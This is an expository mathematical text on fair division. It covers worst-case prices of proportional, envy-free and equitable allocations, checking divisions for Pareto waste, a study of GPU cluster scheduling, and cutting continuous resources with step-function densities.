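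A partial guarantee has a much lower worst-case price. By concavity, F(t) is at least (1 − t)F(0) + tF(1), and F(1) is at least F(0)/n, so the price of guaranteeing a fraction t of the proportional share is at most

n/(n − (n − 1)t).

The example with identical agents attains this bound too. With ten agents, the worst-case price is 1.8 for half of the proportional share, 5.3 for nine tenths of it, and 10 for all of it. The price rises steeply at the end because its denominator becomes small. The worst-case loss grows in proportion to t, and in these three cases it is 45%, 81% and 90% of the unconstrained optimum.

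These bounds require non-negative values. In the earlier example of a good that would do harm if given to agent 2, the unconstrained optimum is 1 and the best envy-free division of the whole good has an efficiency of −1, so the ratio is meaningless. The ratio can also fail when the allocator minimises costs. If a task costs the allocator 0 when agent 1 does it and 1 when agent 2 does it, the minimum cost is 0 and the minimum cost under fairness may be 1/2, which makes the ratio infinite. In such cases the difference is a better measure than the ratio.

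### The worst case when the allocator adds up the agents' values

Most research on the price of fairness concerns the special case u = v. In *The efficiency of fair division*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues scaled each agent's value for everything to 1 and compared the highest total value of any allocation with the highest total value of a fair one. They found that the price of proportionality for two agents is at most 8 − 4√3, or about 1.072. For n agents, it grows in proportion to √n instead of n.

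Their worst case for two agents has two goods. Agent 1 values only the first, at 1. Agent 2 values the first at √3 − 1, about 0.73, and the second at about 0.27. Giving each good to the agent who values it more yields the highest total, 1 + 0.27 = 1.27. Proportionality requires agent 2 to get at least half of its value for both goods, so it also needs about 32% of the first good, which lowers the total to 1.18.

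For larger numbers of agents, Caragiannis and colleagues use m specialists and n − m generalists. Each specialist wants one good of its own, and the generalists value all m goods equally. The highest total is m, reached when every specialist gets its good. Under proportionality, each generalist must get the equivalent of 1/n of all the goods, so the specialists keep only m/n of theirs. The total is then (m² + n − m)/n. With 100 agents, 10 of them specialists, it falls from 10 to 1.9, a factor of 5.26.

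They also proved that the price of proportionality is less than 2√n for large n. For envy-freeness they proved only an upper bound of n − 1/2, and they left open whether the price of envy-freeness is higher than the price of proportionality.

A result of Bertsimas and colleagues closes this gap. It concerns *proportional fairness*, which is different from proportionality and means choosing the allocation that maximises the product of the agents' values. They proved that this allocation's total is at least (2√n − 1)/n times the highest total. For divisible goods this allocation is also envy-free, so the best envy-free total meets the same bound.

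The division that maximises the product of the agents' values is envy-free because it is the outcome of a market with equal budgets, like the one in the proof about equitable divisions. Let N_i be agent i's value for its bundle at the maximum. Moving a little of good j to agent i raises the logarithm of the product at the rate v_ij/N_i, so each good must be held only by agents for whom this rate is highest. If each good's price is that highest rate, every agent's bundle costs Σ_j v_ij x_ij/N_i = 1, and every agent holds only goods that give it the most value for money. Economists call this a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*, which *(Almost Full) EFX Exists for Four Agents (and Beyond)* (2021) credits to Varian.

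The bound on the total also uses the fact that, for any other allocation with values w_i, the sum of the ratios w_i/N_i is at most n. If this sum were larger, moving slightly towards that allocation would raise the product. Let U_i be the agents' values in the allocation with the highest total, and let S be that total.

1. Giving agent i everything is one possible allocation, so 1/N_i ≤ n, and N_i is at least 1/n.
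2. The allocation with the highest total is another, so Σ_i U_i/N_i ≤ n.
3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives S² ≤ (Σ_i U_i/N_i) × (Σ_i U_i N_i), so Σ_i U_i N_i is at least S²/n.
4. No U_i is above 1. The total Σ_i N_i is therefore Σ_i U_i N_i plus Σ_i (1 − U_i)N_i, which together are at least S²/n + (n − S)/n.
5. Dividing S by this gives a price of at most n/(S + n/S − 1). The sum S + n/S is smallest at S = √n, so the price is at most n/(2√n − 1).

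Step 5 shows how the allocator benefits when its values agree with the agents'. Every agent's guarantee of 1/n counts towards the allocator's objective, so a fair total is never below 1, and the price of fairness is low if the highest total is low. Because no agent can contribute more than 1, a high total requires many agents who are already doing well, and a fair division can preserve much of that total. The price is greatest between these two cases, when the highest total is about √n. Neither argument holds for an allocator whose values are unrelated to the agents', since it may place no value on what most agents receive, and a single agent may account for its entire objective.

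If n is a perfect square, the bound n/(2√n − 1) is exactly the price in the example with √n specialists. For other n, Cao, Ding and Granot (2025), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, sharpened the bound of Bertsimas and colleagues. For three or more agents, their bound on the price is the largest value of

mn/(m² − m + n)

over whole numbers m. The example with m specialists has exactly this price, so the formula gives the worst-case price of both proportionality and envy-freeness. For two agents, the bound of Cao and colleagues is a loss of (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%, which is the same as the price of 8 − 4√3 that Caragiannis and colleagues found. In the worst case, then, envy-freeness costs no more than proportionality, although it can cost more in a particular problem. The three departments are an example even with u = v. Their highest total of 2.4 is proportional, but the best envy-free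 total is 2.33.

### Equal values and burdens

The price of equitability is higher. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, when u = v, its worst-case value is between (n + 1)²/(4n) and n. A simple mixture shows that the lower bound is exact.

Let S again be the highest total and U_i agent i's part of it, and set q = 1/(n + 1 − S). The allocator divides a fraction q of every good as in the allocation with the highest total, and gives each agent i a further fraction q(1 − U_i) of every good. These fractions add up to q + q(n − S) = 1, so the allocator hands out everything. Agent i's value is qU_i + q(1 − U_i) = q, the same for everyone. The price is therefore at most S/(nq) = S(n + 1 − S)/n. This bound is largest at S = (n + 1)/2, where it equals (n + 1)²/(4n).

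An example with three agents shows why equitability lowers the total more than proportionality does. Two specialists each want a different good, and one generalist values both goods at 1/2. The highest total is 2. Proportionality requires the generalist to get a third of each good, for a total of 1.67. Equitability requires it to get half of each, because otherwise the specialists would have more than it does, and the total falls to 1.5.

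This table gives the worst-case prices for goods. With unrelated values, the price of equitability is also n, for the same reasons as before, provided the allocator scales the agents' values to the same total.

| Agents | Unrelated values, any of the three rules | u = v, proportional or envy-free | u = v, equitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
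| 9 | 9 | 1.80 | 2.78 |
| 25 | 25 | 2.78 | 6.76 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.26 | 25.50 |

The parent's price of fairness, 1.33, is higher than any price possible with two agents when u = v. If the parent maximised the children's total value, the price would be 1, because the division with the highest total is already fair.

For burdens, the price is the lowest fair total burden divided by the lowest total burden. Here agreement with the agents helps much less.

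| Rule | Two agents | n agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9/8 | between (n + 1)²/4n and n |
| Envy-free | 9/8 | at least (n + 1)²/4n |
| Equitable | 2 | n |

Caragiannis and colleagues found no upper bound on the price of envy-freeness with three or more agents. Their example for proportionality has two tasks. With nine agents, eight assign the first task a burden of 1 and the second a burden of 0, while the ninth assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. The total burden is lowest, at 0.2, when the ninth agent does the first task and somebody else does the second. But proportionality lets the ninth agent bear no more than 1/9, so it can do only 5/9 of the first task. The others do the remaining 4/9 at five times the burden, which raises the total to 0.56, a price of 2.78. The price can be high with burdens because the lowest total can be close to zero, and then even a modest reassignment multiplies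 it. With goods, a fair total is at least 1, so the price is high only if the highest total is large.

### Why the scaling matters

The √n bounds depend on scaling each agent's values so that all the goods together are worth 1 to that agent. Suppose ten agents want a single good, which agent 1 values at 1,000 and the others at 1 each. If the allocator adds these values without scaling them, it can reach a total of 1,000 without fairness and 100.9 with it, a price of 9.9. This is almost the worst case for unscaled values, since the other nine agents add very little to the total. Cao and colleagues prove that without scaling, the worst-case price of proportional fairness grows in proportion to n, and that the loss is greatest when one agent's maximum value is large and all the others' are very small.

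Scaling isn't always appropriate. Cao and colleagues give the examples of organ transplants, where planners measure benefit in quality-adjusted life-years, and air traffic, where they measure hours of delay. A year of life should count the same for every patient, regardless of how much each could gain at most. Such a planner should use the column for unrelated values to judge the worst case, even though its objective is made up of the recipients' own benefits.

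### A shared computing cluster

Mo, Xu and Lau (2024), in *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, applied the envy-free program to a cluster of GPUs that several users share to train machine-learning models. The agents are the users, and the goods are the types of GPU. A user's value for a type of GPU is how fast their model trains on it, relative to the slowest type. The operator wants to maximise the sum of these relative speeds, so u = v, but the users' values are not scaled to the same total.

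Fast GPUs help some models much more than others. In one set of measurements, the image-recognition model VGG trained 1.39 times as fast on an RTX 3090 as on the slowest GPU, an RTX 3070, while an LSTM language model trained 2.15 times as fast. Suppose the two users share one GPU of each type, and each model's speed on the 3070 counts as 1. The highest total speed is 3.15, with the LSTM user getting the whole 3090. Under either fairness rule, the VGG user gets the 3070 and 14% of the time on the 3090, and the total is 3.04. The highest total is only 1.035 times the fair one. Splitting both GPUs equally would give 2.77, so fairness doesn't require most of the loss from an equal split.

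Mo and colleagues also give an example in which the second GPU is 5 times as fast as the first for one user and twice as fast for the other. The total is 6 without fairness and 5.25 under envy-freeness, so the price is 1.14. This exceeds the two-agent limit of 1.072 because the values are not scaled. Scaling them would lower the price to 1.04.

The paper's main comparison is with two existing schedulers. Gandiva-fair starts from an equal split and lets users trade fast GPUs for slow ones. Gavel tries to give all users the same percentage gain over an equal split. Both guarantee each user its proportional share, but neither guarantees envy-freeness. In one of the paper's examples, three users share two GPUs, and the second GPU is 2, 3 and 4 times as fast as the first for users 1, 2 and 3. The first two rows and the last row of this table follow from these speeds.

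| Method | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraints | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Best proportional | 1 | 1.33 | 2.22 | 4.56 |
| Best envy-free | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Gandiva-fair | 1.18 | 1.41 | 1.76 | 4.35 |
| Gavel | 1.09 | 1.44 | 1.80 | 4.33 |
| Equal split | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 4 |

Even under envy-freeness, the strictest rule here, the linear program reaches a higher total than Gandiva-fair or Gavel does with a weaker guarantee. These two schedulers improve on the equal split step by step or by a fixed formula, so they can miss better fair divisions.

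Mo and colleagues then ran all three methods on a real cluster of 24 GPUs, eight each of the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090. Twenty users trained image and language models, each running one type of job. Based on speeds measured beforehand, the envy-free program's total training speed was 20% higher than the other schedulers'. In the actual run the advantage was 32%, but that includes the effect of a better method of placing jobs on machines, which is separate from the linear program. Mo and colleagues compared their method only with other fair schedulers, so these figures show how much an allocator can gain by choosing the best fair division, but not how much efficiency it loses by requiring fairness.

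The same experiment does give a rough idea of how much efficiency is lost by requiring equal values. In a second version of the program, Mo and colleagues replaced the envy constraints with a requirement that all users train at the same relative speed, to protect against false reports. The calculated total was then about the same as the other schedulers', so the 20% advantage disappeared.

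## Checking the solution for waste

The price of fairness measures only the allocator's loss. The agents can lose too, because the program gives them more than fairness requires only if that suits the allocator. Its solution can satisfy every fairness constraint and still not be Pareto optimal, because there may be trades left that all the agents would accept.

### Trades that hurt only the allocator

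Two agents and two goods are enough to produce such waste.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's own value | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Agent 2's own value | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Allocator's value if agent 1 has it | 0 | 1 |
| Allocator's value if agent 2 has it | 1 | 0 |

The allocator wants each good to go to the agent who likes it less. Let a be the fraction of A that agent 2 gets and b the fraction of B that agent 1 gets, so that the allocator's efficiency is a + b. Each agent must have a value of at least 0.5, which gives

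0.6a − 0.4b ≤ 0.1 and 0.6b − 0.4a ≤ 0.1.

Adding the two constraints gives 0.2(a + b) ≤ 0.2, so the efficiency is at most 1. It reaches 1 only when both constraints hold with equality, at a = b = 0.5, so the only optimum is the equal split, which each agent values at 0.5. If agent 1 then traded its half of B for agent 2's half of A, agent 1 would have all of A and agent 2 all of B. Each would value its share at 0.6, but the allocator's efficiency would fall to 0.

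The waste can be much larger than this. Suppose each of n agents wants a different good and nothing else, and the allocator gains 1 from every good that goes to somebody who doesn't want it. To be fair, an allocation must give each agent at least 1/n of the good it wants. The optimal allocation gives each agent exactly that share, although all the agents could have n times as much.

An allocator may not mind this. For example, a parent who thinks the children misjudge the companies does not want to give them the division they like best. But if the agents are free to trade afterwards, they can undo the allocator's plan.

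### Testing a division

Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi describe a test based on trading cycles. In a cycle, each agent gives some of a good it holds to the next agent and receives some of another good from the previous one. Each agent's ratio is its value for the whole of the good it gives divided by its value for the whole of the good it receives. If the product of these ratios is below 1, the agents can choose amounts that make all of them better off. A division of goods is Pareto optimal exactly when no cycle has a product below 1 and nobody holds any of a good that is worthless to them but valuable to someone else.

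In the two-good example, agent 1 gives B for A and agent 2 gives A for B, so the product is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.44. In the inheritance example, the lowest product is 4/1 × 2/5 = 1.6, which comes from child 1 offering farmland for savings, so the parent's best fair division has no waste. The company's envy-free optimum has no waste either.

With three or more agents, checking every pair isn't enough. In the earlier example of three agents who could pass their goods around a circle, no two can gain by trading only with each other, but the cycle through all three has a product of 1/8. The test is still fast, with a running time that grows no faster than nm(n + m).

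A linear program can both detect the waste and find the trade. Caragiannis, Hansen and Rathi (2023), in *On the complexity of Pareto-optimal and envy-free lotteries*, use one for lotteries, and it carries over directly to divisible goods. The division x under test is now a constant, and the program looks for a better division y:

maximise Σ_i t_i

subject to Σ_j v_ij y_ij ≥ Σ_j v_ij x_ij + t_i for every agent i, Σ_i y_ij = 1 for every good j, and all y_ij and t_i ≥ 0.

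Here t_i is agent i's gain. If the maximum is 0, x is Pareto optimal. Otherwise, y is a Pareto optimal division that every agent likes at least as much as x. In the two-good example, the maximum is 0.2, a gain of 0.1 for each agent.

If x is proportional, so is y, because nobody's value falls. *A polynomial-time algorithm for computing a Pareto optimal and almost proportional allocation* (2019) uses this fact for indivisible goods. It starts from a proportional fractional allocation, improves it until it is Pareto optimal, and then rounds it. Under proportionality, the trades left at the allocator's optimum also cannot raise the allocator's efficiency, since otherwise the program would have chosen y. But y may not be envy-free even if x is, because a trade between two agents can make a third one envious.

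### When the allocator adds up the agents' values

If the allocator's objective is the agents' total value (u = v), a trade that helps some agents and hurts none raises the objective. Such a trade also keeps a proportional division proportional, so no such trade remains at the optimum under proportionality. The same holds for envy-freeness with two agents, where the two rules are equivalent. Brams and colleagues prove the two-agent case differently.

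They also rule out waste under envy-freeness for any number of agents with *piecewise uniform* values. Such an agent wants only some parts of the resource and cares only about how much of them it gets. For example, somebody might need time on a backup server only while their own computer is idle. If every part goes to an agent who wants it, the total amount of wanted resource that agents receive cannot grow, so no other division can be better for one agent and worse for none. If an agent held a part that only others want, the allocator could instead divide that part equally among all agents. This would raise the total without causing envy, so the original division was not optimal.

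Neither result protects agents from an allocator that has its own table of values. The first example has only two agents, and the agents who each want a single good have piecewise uniform values.

For other values, waste is possible even with u = v, once there are three agents. Brams and colleagues needed an automated search to find a first example. A modified version has a cake in three equal intervals, which act as three divisible goods:

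| | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's value | 51/101 | 50/101 | 0 |
| Agent 2's value | 50/101 | 51/101 | 0 |
| Agent 3's value | 51/111 | 10/111 | 50/111 |

Without fairness constraints, agent i gets interval i, for a total of 1.4604. But agent 3 then envies agent 1, because it values interval 1 at 51/111 and interval 3 at 50/111.

Agent 2 values interval 1 almost as much as agent 1 does, so moving some of it to agent 2 removes the envy at little loss. Moving 1/51 of it would satisfy agent 3, but agent 1 would then envy agent 2. Agent 2 therefore has to give agent 1 some of interval 2 in return. This revives a little of agent 3's envy, so slightly more of interval 1 has to move. If p is the fraction of interval 1 that moves to agent 2 and q is the fraction of interval 2 that moves to agent 1, the two critical constraints are

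51p − 10q ≥ 1, so that agent 3 does not envy agent 1, and

102p − 100q ≤ 1, so that agent 1 does not envy agent 2.

Both hold with equality at p = 3/136 (about 2.2%) and q = 1/80 (1.25%). The optimum therefore gives agent 1 about 97.8% of interval 1 and 1.25% of interval 2, agent 2 the rest of both, and agent 3 all of interval 3. The total is 1.4600.

Agents 1 and 2 now each hold a little of the interval the other likes better. If agent 1 swapped its 1.25% of interval 2 for agent 2's 1.25% of interval 1, each would gain about 0.0001. But agent 3 values interval 1 5.1 times as much as interval 2, so the swap would raise its value for agent 1's bundle from 0.4505 to 0.4551. Agent 3 would then envy agent 1, because its own bundle would still be worth 0.4505 to it. A smaller swap would also cause envy, because agent 3's constraint has no slack.

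The loss here is tiny, and Brams and colleagues report that it was very small in every example they could construct. They had no proof that it is always small, but if it is, they would rather keep the division envy-free than make the swap. With a separate allocator, the loss can be large, as in the case where the agents could have had n times as much.

The example also shows the limits of a remark by Cohler and colleagues that an optimal envy-free division is also a Pareto-efficient envy-free one. They meant that no other *envy-free* division is better for some agent and worse for none. This is correct for u = v, but the division may not be Pareto optimal among all divisions. They offered their linear program as a simple alternative to an elaborate algorithm by Reijnierse and Potters, but according to Brams and colleagues that algorithm finds divisions that are Pareto optimal among all divisions.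 With a separate allocator, even the claim about envy-free divisions fails. In the two-good example, giving A to agent 1 and B to agent 2 is envy-free and better for both agents than the optimum.

### The best division without waste

Pareto optimality fails the averaging test. If the allocator knew the weights λ_i of Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, it would only have to set x_ij to 0 wherever another agent has a higher weighted value for good j, which is a linear constraint. But it has to find the weights and the shares together, which is harder because the weights determine which shares must be 0.

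With two agents, the allocator can find the best fair division by searching. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so the allocator ranks the goods by agent 1's value divided by agent 2's. In a Pareto optimal division, agent 1 takes goods from the top of the ranking and agent 2 from the bottom, and they share only goods at the dividing point. The allocator moves this point along the ranking and keeps the best division that is fair.

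In the two-good example, that division gives agent 1 five sixths of A and agent 2 everything else. The agents' values are 0.5 and 0.67, and the allocator's efficiency is 1/6, compared with 1 at the equal split. The mirror-image division, in which agent 2 gets 0.5, is equally good. If the agents can trade until no trade helps them both, 1/6 is also the highest efficiency the allocator can keep from any fair starting division.

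For the three-agent cake, a Pareto optimal division cannot both give agent 1 some of interval 2 and give agent 2 some of interval 1. The allocator can solve the envy-free program twice, once with agent 1 getting none of interval 2 and once with agent 2 getting none of interval 1.

| | Agents' total value |
|---|---|
| No fairness constraints | 1.46035 |
| Envy-free | 1.46001 |
| Envy-free, agent 1 gets none of interval 2 | 1.45999 |
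| Envy-free, agent 2 gets none of interval 1 | 1.45991 |

In the third row's division, agents 2 and 3 each get 1/153 of interval 1. This division is Pareto optimal, so it is the best one without envy or waste. Avoiding waste lowers the total by only 0.00002.

The number of patterns of who may hold what grows with the number of agents and goods. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi prove that for a fixed number of agents, it grows only polynomially with the number of goods, except when many goods have the same ratio of values. When the growth is polynomial, the allocator can solve one linear program for each pattern.

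If the number of agents can grow too, the problem may be much harder. Caragiannis, Hansen and Rathi study lotteries over a given list of ways to divide items into bundles, and prove that deciding whether some envy-free and Pareto optimal lottery reaches a given total value is NP-complete. In the proof, Pareto optimality turns a continuous choice into a yes-or-no one. For each of many triplets of elements, the lottery can use two ways of dividing the items, but mixing them is wasteful because a third way is nearly as good for both of the agents concerned. The lottery can't use the third way instead, because envy-freeness would force those agents to share with many others and the total value would fall too far. Each triplet therefore has to be almost entirely "in" or "out", and the envy constraints hold only if the triplets that are "in" cover every element exactly once. Deciding whether such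 a cover exists is a well-known NP-complete problem.

This doesn't settle the case of divisible goods, which may still be easy. The proof allows an agent's value for a bundle to depend on how the remaining items are bundled, whereas additive values depend only on the shares.

For divisible goods with u = v, Brams and colleagues called finding a fast algorithm for the best envy-free and Pareto optimal division their most important open problem. *Beyond Cake Cutting* (Caragiannis, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2022) still listed it as open, even for piecewise constant values, which are equivalent to divisible goods. It still appears to be open when the number of agents is unlimited. The problem is at least as hard when the allocator has its own table, because u = v is a special case.

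For burdens, the set to search can even be disconnected. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2016) found in *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* that the envy-free and Pareto optimal divisions among n agents can form close to 2n/3 separate pieces.

### Changing the objective

An allocator that finds waste can put some weight w on the agents' values and maximise

Σ_i Σ_j (u_ij + w v_ij) x_ij.

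The program stays linear. Under proportionality, a large enough w always removes the waste, because the agents' total value then dominates the objective. In the two-good example, however, the solution changes abruptly at w = 5. The objective equals (1 − 0.2w)(a + b) + 1.2w, so the equal split is optimal up to that point, and above it the agents get their favourite goods and the allocator gets nothing. To reach the division worth 1/6, the allocator has to weight the agents unequally, for instance with a weight of 6 on agent 2's values and none on agent 1's.

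Under envy-freeness, this method can fail whatever the value of w. For the three-agent cake, u = v, so the extra term only multiplies the objective by 1 + w and the wasteful division remains optimal.

A milder remedy is to run the second program, which chooses among tied solutions, with the agents' total value as its objective. This removes only waste that doesn't benefit the allocator, so it changes nothing in the two-good example, where the optimum is unique. To reduce the waste there, the allocator would have to accept a lower efficiency, and each 0.1 it gave up would add only 0.02 to the agents' total.

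### Maximising the product of the agents' values

The allocator can also drop its own objective and choose the division that maximises the product of the agents' values, called *Nash welfare*. This division is envy-free and Pareto optimal, and Barman and colleagues note that it can be found with a convex program due to Eisenberg and Gale. *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations* (Aziz and Ye, 2013) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the same kind of market outcome on a cake with piecewise constant values.

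What the allocator loses by this depends on how far its values diverge from the agents'.

| | Allocator's best envy-free efficiency | Efficiency at the maximum product |
|---|---|---|
| Three departments | 15 | 15 |
| Inheritance | 12 | 10.375 |
| Two-good example | 1 | 0 |

The company loses nothing, because the two methods happen to produce the same division. In the inheritance, child 1's share of the farm falls from 40% to 7.5%, and the children's values become 5.3 and 6.625. In the two-good example, the agents get the goods that the allocator didn't want them to have.

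The allocator can rarely recover anything by choosing among divisions that tie for the maximum product. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that all such divisions give the agents the same values, and that for almost all tables only one division produces those values. An allocator that cares who gets what should therefore use this rule as a fallback, or as a benchmark for what the agents could have had.

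The rule also loses its guarantee when there are limits on what each agent may receive. Cookson, Shah and Verma's *Fair and Efficient Balanced Allocations for Additive Valuations* requires agents to receive nearly equal numbers of goods, and counts a division as wasteful only if a better one obeys the same limit. For divisible goods, it proves that some division within the limit is always both envy-free and Pareto optimal in this sense, but maximising the product may not find one. Suppose two agents must each receive one unit in total from two goods. Agent 1 values the goods at 10 and 9, and agent 2 values them at 1 and 0. The product is highest, at 9, when agent 2 gets all of the first good and agent 1 gets all of the second, but agent 1 then envies agent 2. The equal split has a product of only 4.75, but it is the only envy-free division within the limit. It is also Pareto optimal, because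 any other division within the limit that is better for one agent is worse for the other.

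## Dividing land, time and other continuous resources

Researchers usually model a continuous resource, such as land, machine time or radio spectrum, as the interval from 0 to 1, called the cake. They describe each agent's tastes with a *value density* v_i(x), which measures how much agent i values each point x. Agent i's value for a piece is the area under this density over that piece. The allocator also has a density u_i(x) for each agent, which measures how much the allocator values agent i having point x. A piece can consist of several separate intervals unless the allocator rules that out.

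### From densities to goods

The linear program requires goods whose value, to every agent and to the allocator, is proportional to the amount allocated. A continuous resource can be divided into such goods if every density is *piecewise constant*, or a step function. In Cohler and colleagues' example of advertising time, an advertiser may want the commercial break of a particular programme without caring which minute of it they get.

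The reduction has four steps.

1. Mark 0, 1 and every point at which any agent's density or any of the allocator's densities jumps.
2. Treat each subinterval between neighbouring marks as one good. Its value to agent i is agent i's density there times the length of the subinterval, and the allocator's values follow in the same way.
3. Solve the linear program for these goods.
4. Cut each subinterval into lengths proportional to the shares.

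In step 4, it doesn't matter which part of a subinterval an agent gets, because no density changes inside it.

Aumann and colleagues describe a town whose residents and organisations all want to use its conference hall. Suppose the town divides ten hours between two clubs. The clubs' densities jump only at hour 5. The town's density for club 1 jumps at hour 8, because club 1's evening events attract visitors. That makes three goods:

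| | Hours 0–5 | Hours 5–8 | Hours 8–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club 1's own value | 15 (3 per hour) | 3 (1 per hour) | 2 (1 per hour) | 20 |
| Club 2's own value | 5 (1 per hour) | 9 (3 per hour) | 6 (3 per hour) | 20 |
| Town's value if club 1 has it | 15 (3 per hour) | 9 (3 per hour) | 12 (6 per hour) | 36 |
| Town's value if club 2 has it | 5 (1 per hour) | 3 (1 per hour) | 2 (1 per hour) | 10 |

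The town would like club 1 to have the hall all day, but club 2 must get time that it values at 10. For each unit of value that club 2 gains, the town loses 2 in the first period, 0.67 in the second and 1.67 in the third. Club 2 therefore gets hours 5 to 8 and a sixth (20 minutes) of the third period. The town's efficiency is 28.33, and club 1 values its time at 16.67.

If the town forgot to mark its own jump at hour 8, the program would treat hours 5 to 10 as a single good and give club 2 two thirds of it. Club 2 would again get 3 hours and 20 minutes, but the program would no longer determine which part of the interval that is. The efficiency would still be 28.33 if club 2's time started at hour 5, but only 23.33 if it came at the end of the day.

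The linear program stays small. Cohler and colleagues count at most two marks for each step of an agent's density. Ten agents with 20 steps each produce at most 400 marks, which gives about 4,000 variables, or 8,000 if the allocator's ten densities are equally detailed. Bu and colleagues note that every result for divisible goods carries over, including the existence of a doubly envy-free division.

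The reduction also works for resources that aren't a line, such as land. A ministry can divide a map into regions where every density is constant and treat each region as a good. It could also cut the land into parallel strips and treat it as an interval, but Aumann and colleagues warn that this can lose a lot of value, even though the division stays fair.

### Smooth densities

If densities vary smoothly, no subinterval is uniform and 1/n of the length need not be 1/n of the value, but a fair division still exists. Bu and colleagues cite Noga Alon's 1987 proof that, for any finite set of densities, the resource can be divided into n pieces that are each worth exactly 1/n of the total under every density. Applying this result to the agents' and the allocator's densities together gives a doubly envy-free division.

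To find a good division, Cohler and colleagues replace the agents' densities with step functions. They scale each agent's total value to 1 and assume that, except at a finite number of jumps, moving a distance d changes a density by at most K × d, where K is called the *Lipschitz constant*. They cut the cake into about 4K/ε equal subintervals, on each of which a density varies by at most ε/4. On each subinterval, they replace the density with its maximum there, rounded up slightly, so that the step function is never below the true density and exceeds it by at most ε/2. They then solve the linear program, allowing envy of up to ε/2.

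The result has envy of at most ε, and its total value is at most ε below that of the best envy-free division. The proof compares the two sets of densities.

1. Take the best envy-free division by the true densities. Switching to the step functions raises the value of any piece by at most ε/2, so this division has envy of at most ε/2 by the step functions. The program could have chosen it.
2. By the step functions, the program's own division therefore has at least as high a total.
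3. Switching back to the true densities lowers the total by at most ε/2, because the pieces do not overlap and their combined length is at most 1.
4. Switching back also lowers an agent's value for its own piece by at most ε/2 and doesn't raise its value for any other piece. The envy is therefore at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The proof also works for a separate allocator that approximates its own densities in the same way. The loss in step 3 is then measured in the allocator's units. The method also works for proportionality.

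The running time is polynomial in n, K, 1/ε and the logarithm of the highest density. For a density of 2x, K is 2, so an ε of 0.01 requires 800 subintervals, or 8,000 variables for ten agents. A density 100 times as steep would require 80,000 subintervals.

### Irrational cuts

With step functions, rational data give rational shares, but this can fail when densities slope. An agent with density x on [0, 1] values the interval from 0 to c at c²/2 and the whole cake at 1/2. To give the agent a piece from the left end worth exactly half the cake to it, the allocator has to cut at c = √2/2 ≈ 0.707, which is irrational. This happens because the value of the piece is quadratic in the position of the cut, and quadratic equations with rational coefficients can have irrational solutions.

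Allowing agents several pieces doesn't avoid the problem. In an example from Cohler and colleagues, agent 2 has density 2x, while agent 1 has density 1/2 up to x = 1/4 and (32x + 1)/18 after that. Agent 1 values the first quarter more than agent 2 does, but it is worth only 1/8 to agent 1, who needs another 3/8. Of the rest, agent 1's density is highest relative to agent 2's just after 1/4, so the best envy-free division extends agent 1's piece from there to a cut c. This cut solves 16c² + c − 8 = 0, so c = (−1 + 3√57)/32, or about 0.677.

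An allocator can calculate such a cut to any number of digits, but the work needed for each extra digit depends on the method. For two agents with piecewise-linear densities, Cohler and colleagues give a method whose running time is polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε), rather than 1/ε. It uses their two-agent ratio rule and finds the cut-off ratio by repeated halving. Ten more binary digits of accuracy take about ten more halvings, whereas the step-function method would need about 1,000 times as many subintervals.

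The two-agent method also has a better guarantee, with envy of at most ε and a total value at least as high as in the best exactly envy-free division. The search stops just before the envious agent has its full half, which leaves slightly more of the cake with the agent who values it more. Cohler and colleagues left the case of more than two agents open.

### When the allocator can only ask questions

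So far the allocator has had a complete description of every density. Most research on cake cutting instead uses the *Robertson–Webb query model*, in which an algorithm can ask an agent only how much a given interval is worth and where a piece starting at a given point reaches a given value.

Aumann and colleagues prove that when agents can receive several pieces, no deterministic algorithm in this model can guarantee more than 1/n of the highest possible total value, however many queries it makes. Here is the argument, with each agent's total value scaled to 1.

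1. Let all the agents answer as if they valued the cake evenly. The algorithm stops after finitely many questions and outputs a division, whose total value is 1 by these answers.
2. Mark every point that appeared in a question, an answer or the final division. Between each pair of neighbouring marks, make a thin sliver for each agent and move almost all of that agent's value for the gap into its own sliver.
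3. Every interval between two marks is worth the same as before, so all the answers stay the same (a tiny leftover value at the end of each gap takes care of the second kind of question). The algorithm outputs the same division, which still has a total value of 1.
4. Giving every agent its own slivers would have a total value of almost n.

Every proportional division has a total value of at least 1, so any algorithm that finds one does at least this well. Many query algorithms find proportional divisions.

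Fairness constraints do not make the problem easier, because the division in step 4 is envy-free. Knowing its own densities exactly does not help the allocator either. Suppose the allocator gains only from what agent 1 receives, and values every part of the cake equally when agent 1 receives it. If all the agents answer as if they valued the cake evenly, a fair division can give agent 1 at most 1/n of it. But the other agents might actually value only extremely thin slivers, in which case the allocator could have given agent 1 nearly the whole cake.

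The step-function method avoids this problem by assuming a limit K on how steeply value densities can change, which rules out very thin slivers of high value. Cohler and colleagues point out that their method needs only approximate densities at a polynomial number of points, so an allocator that trusts the limit can ask for just those densities.

Without such a limit, even satisfying the fairness constraint is difficult. Bu and colleagues note that researchers found a method for envy-free division in the query model only in 2016, and that its running time is exponential. They therefore leave the allocator's problem open in this model.

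### One connected piece for each agent

The linear program can give an agent many scattered pieces, which may be fine for computing time but not for farmland or a conference. The mathematician Walter Stromquist, quoted in *Contiguous Cake Cutting* (Goldberg, Hollender and Suksompong, 2019), complained that an agent hoping for a modest interval may get "a countable union of crumbs". If each of the n agents must get one connected piece, the allocator makes only n − 1 cuts. Stromquist proved in 1980 that an envy-free division of this kind always exists.

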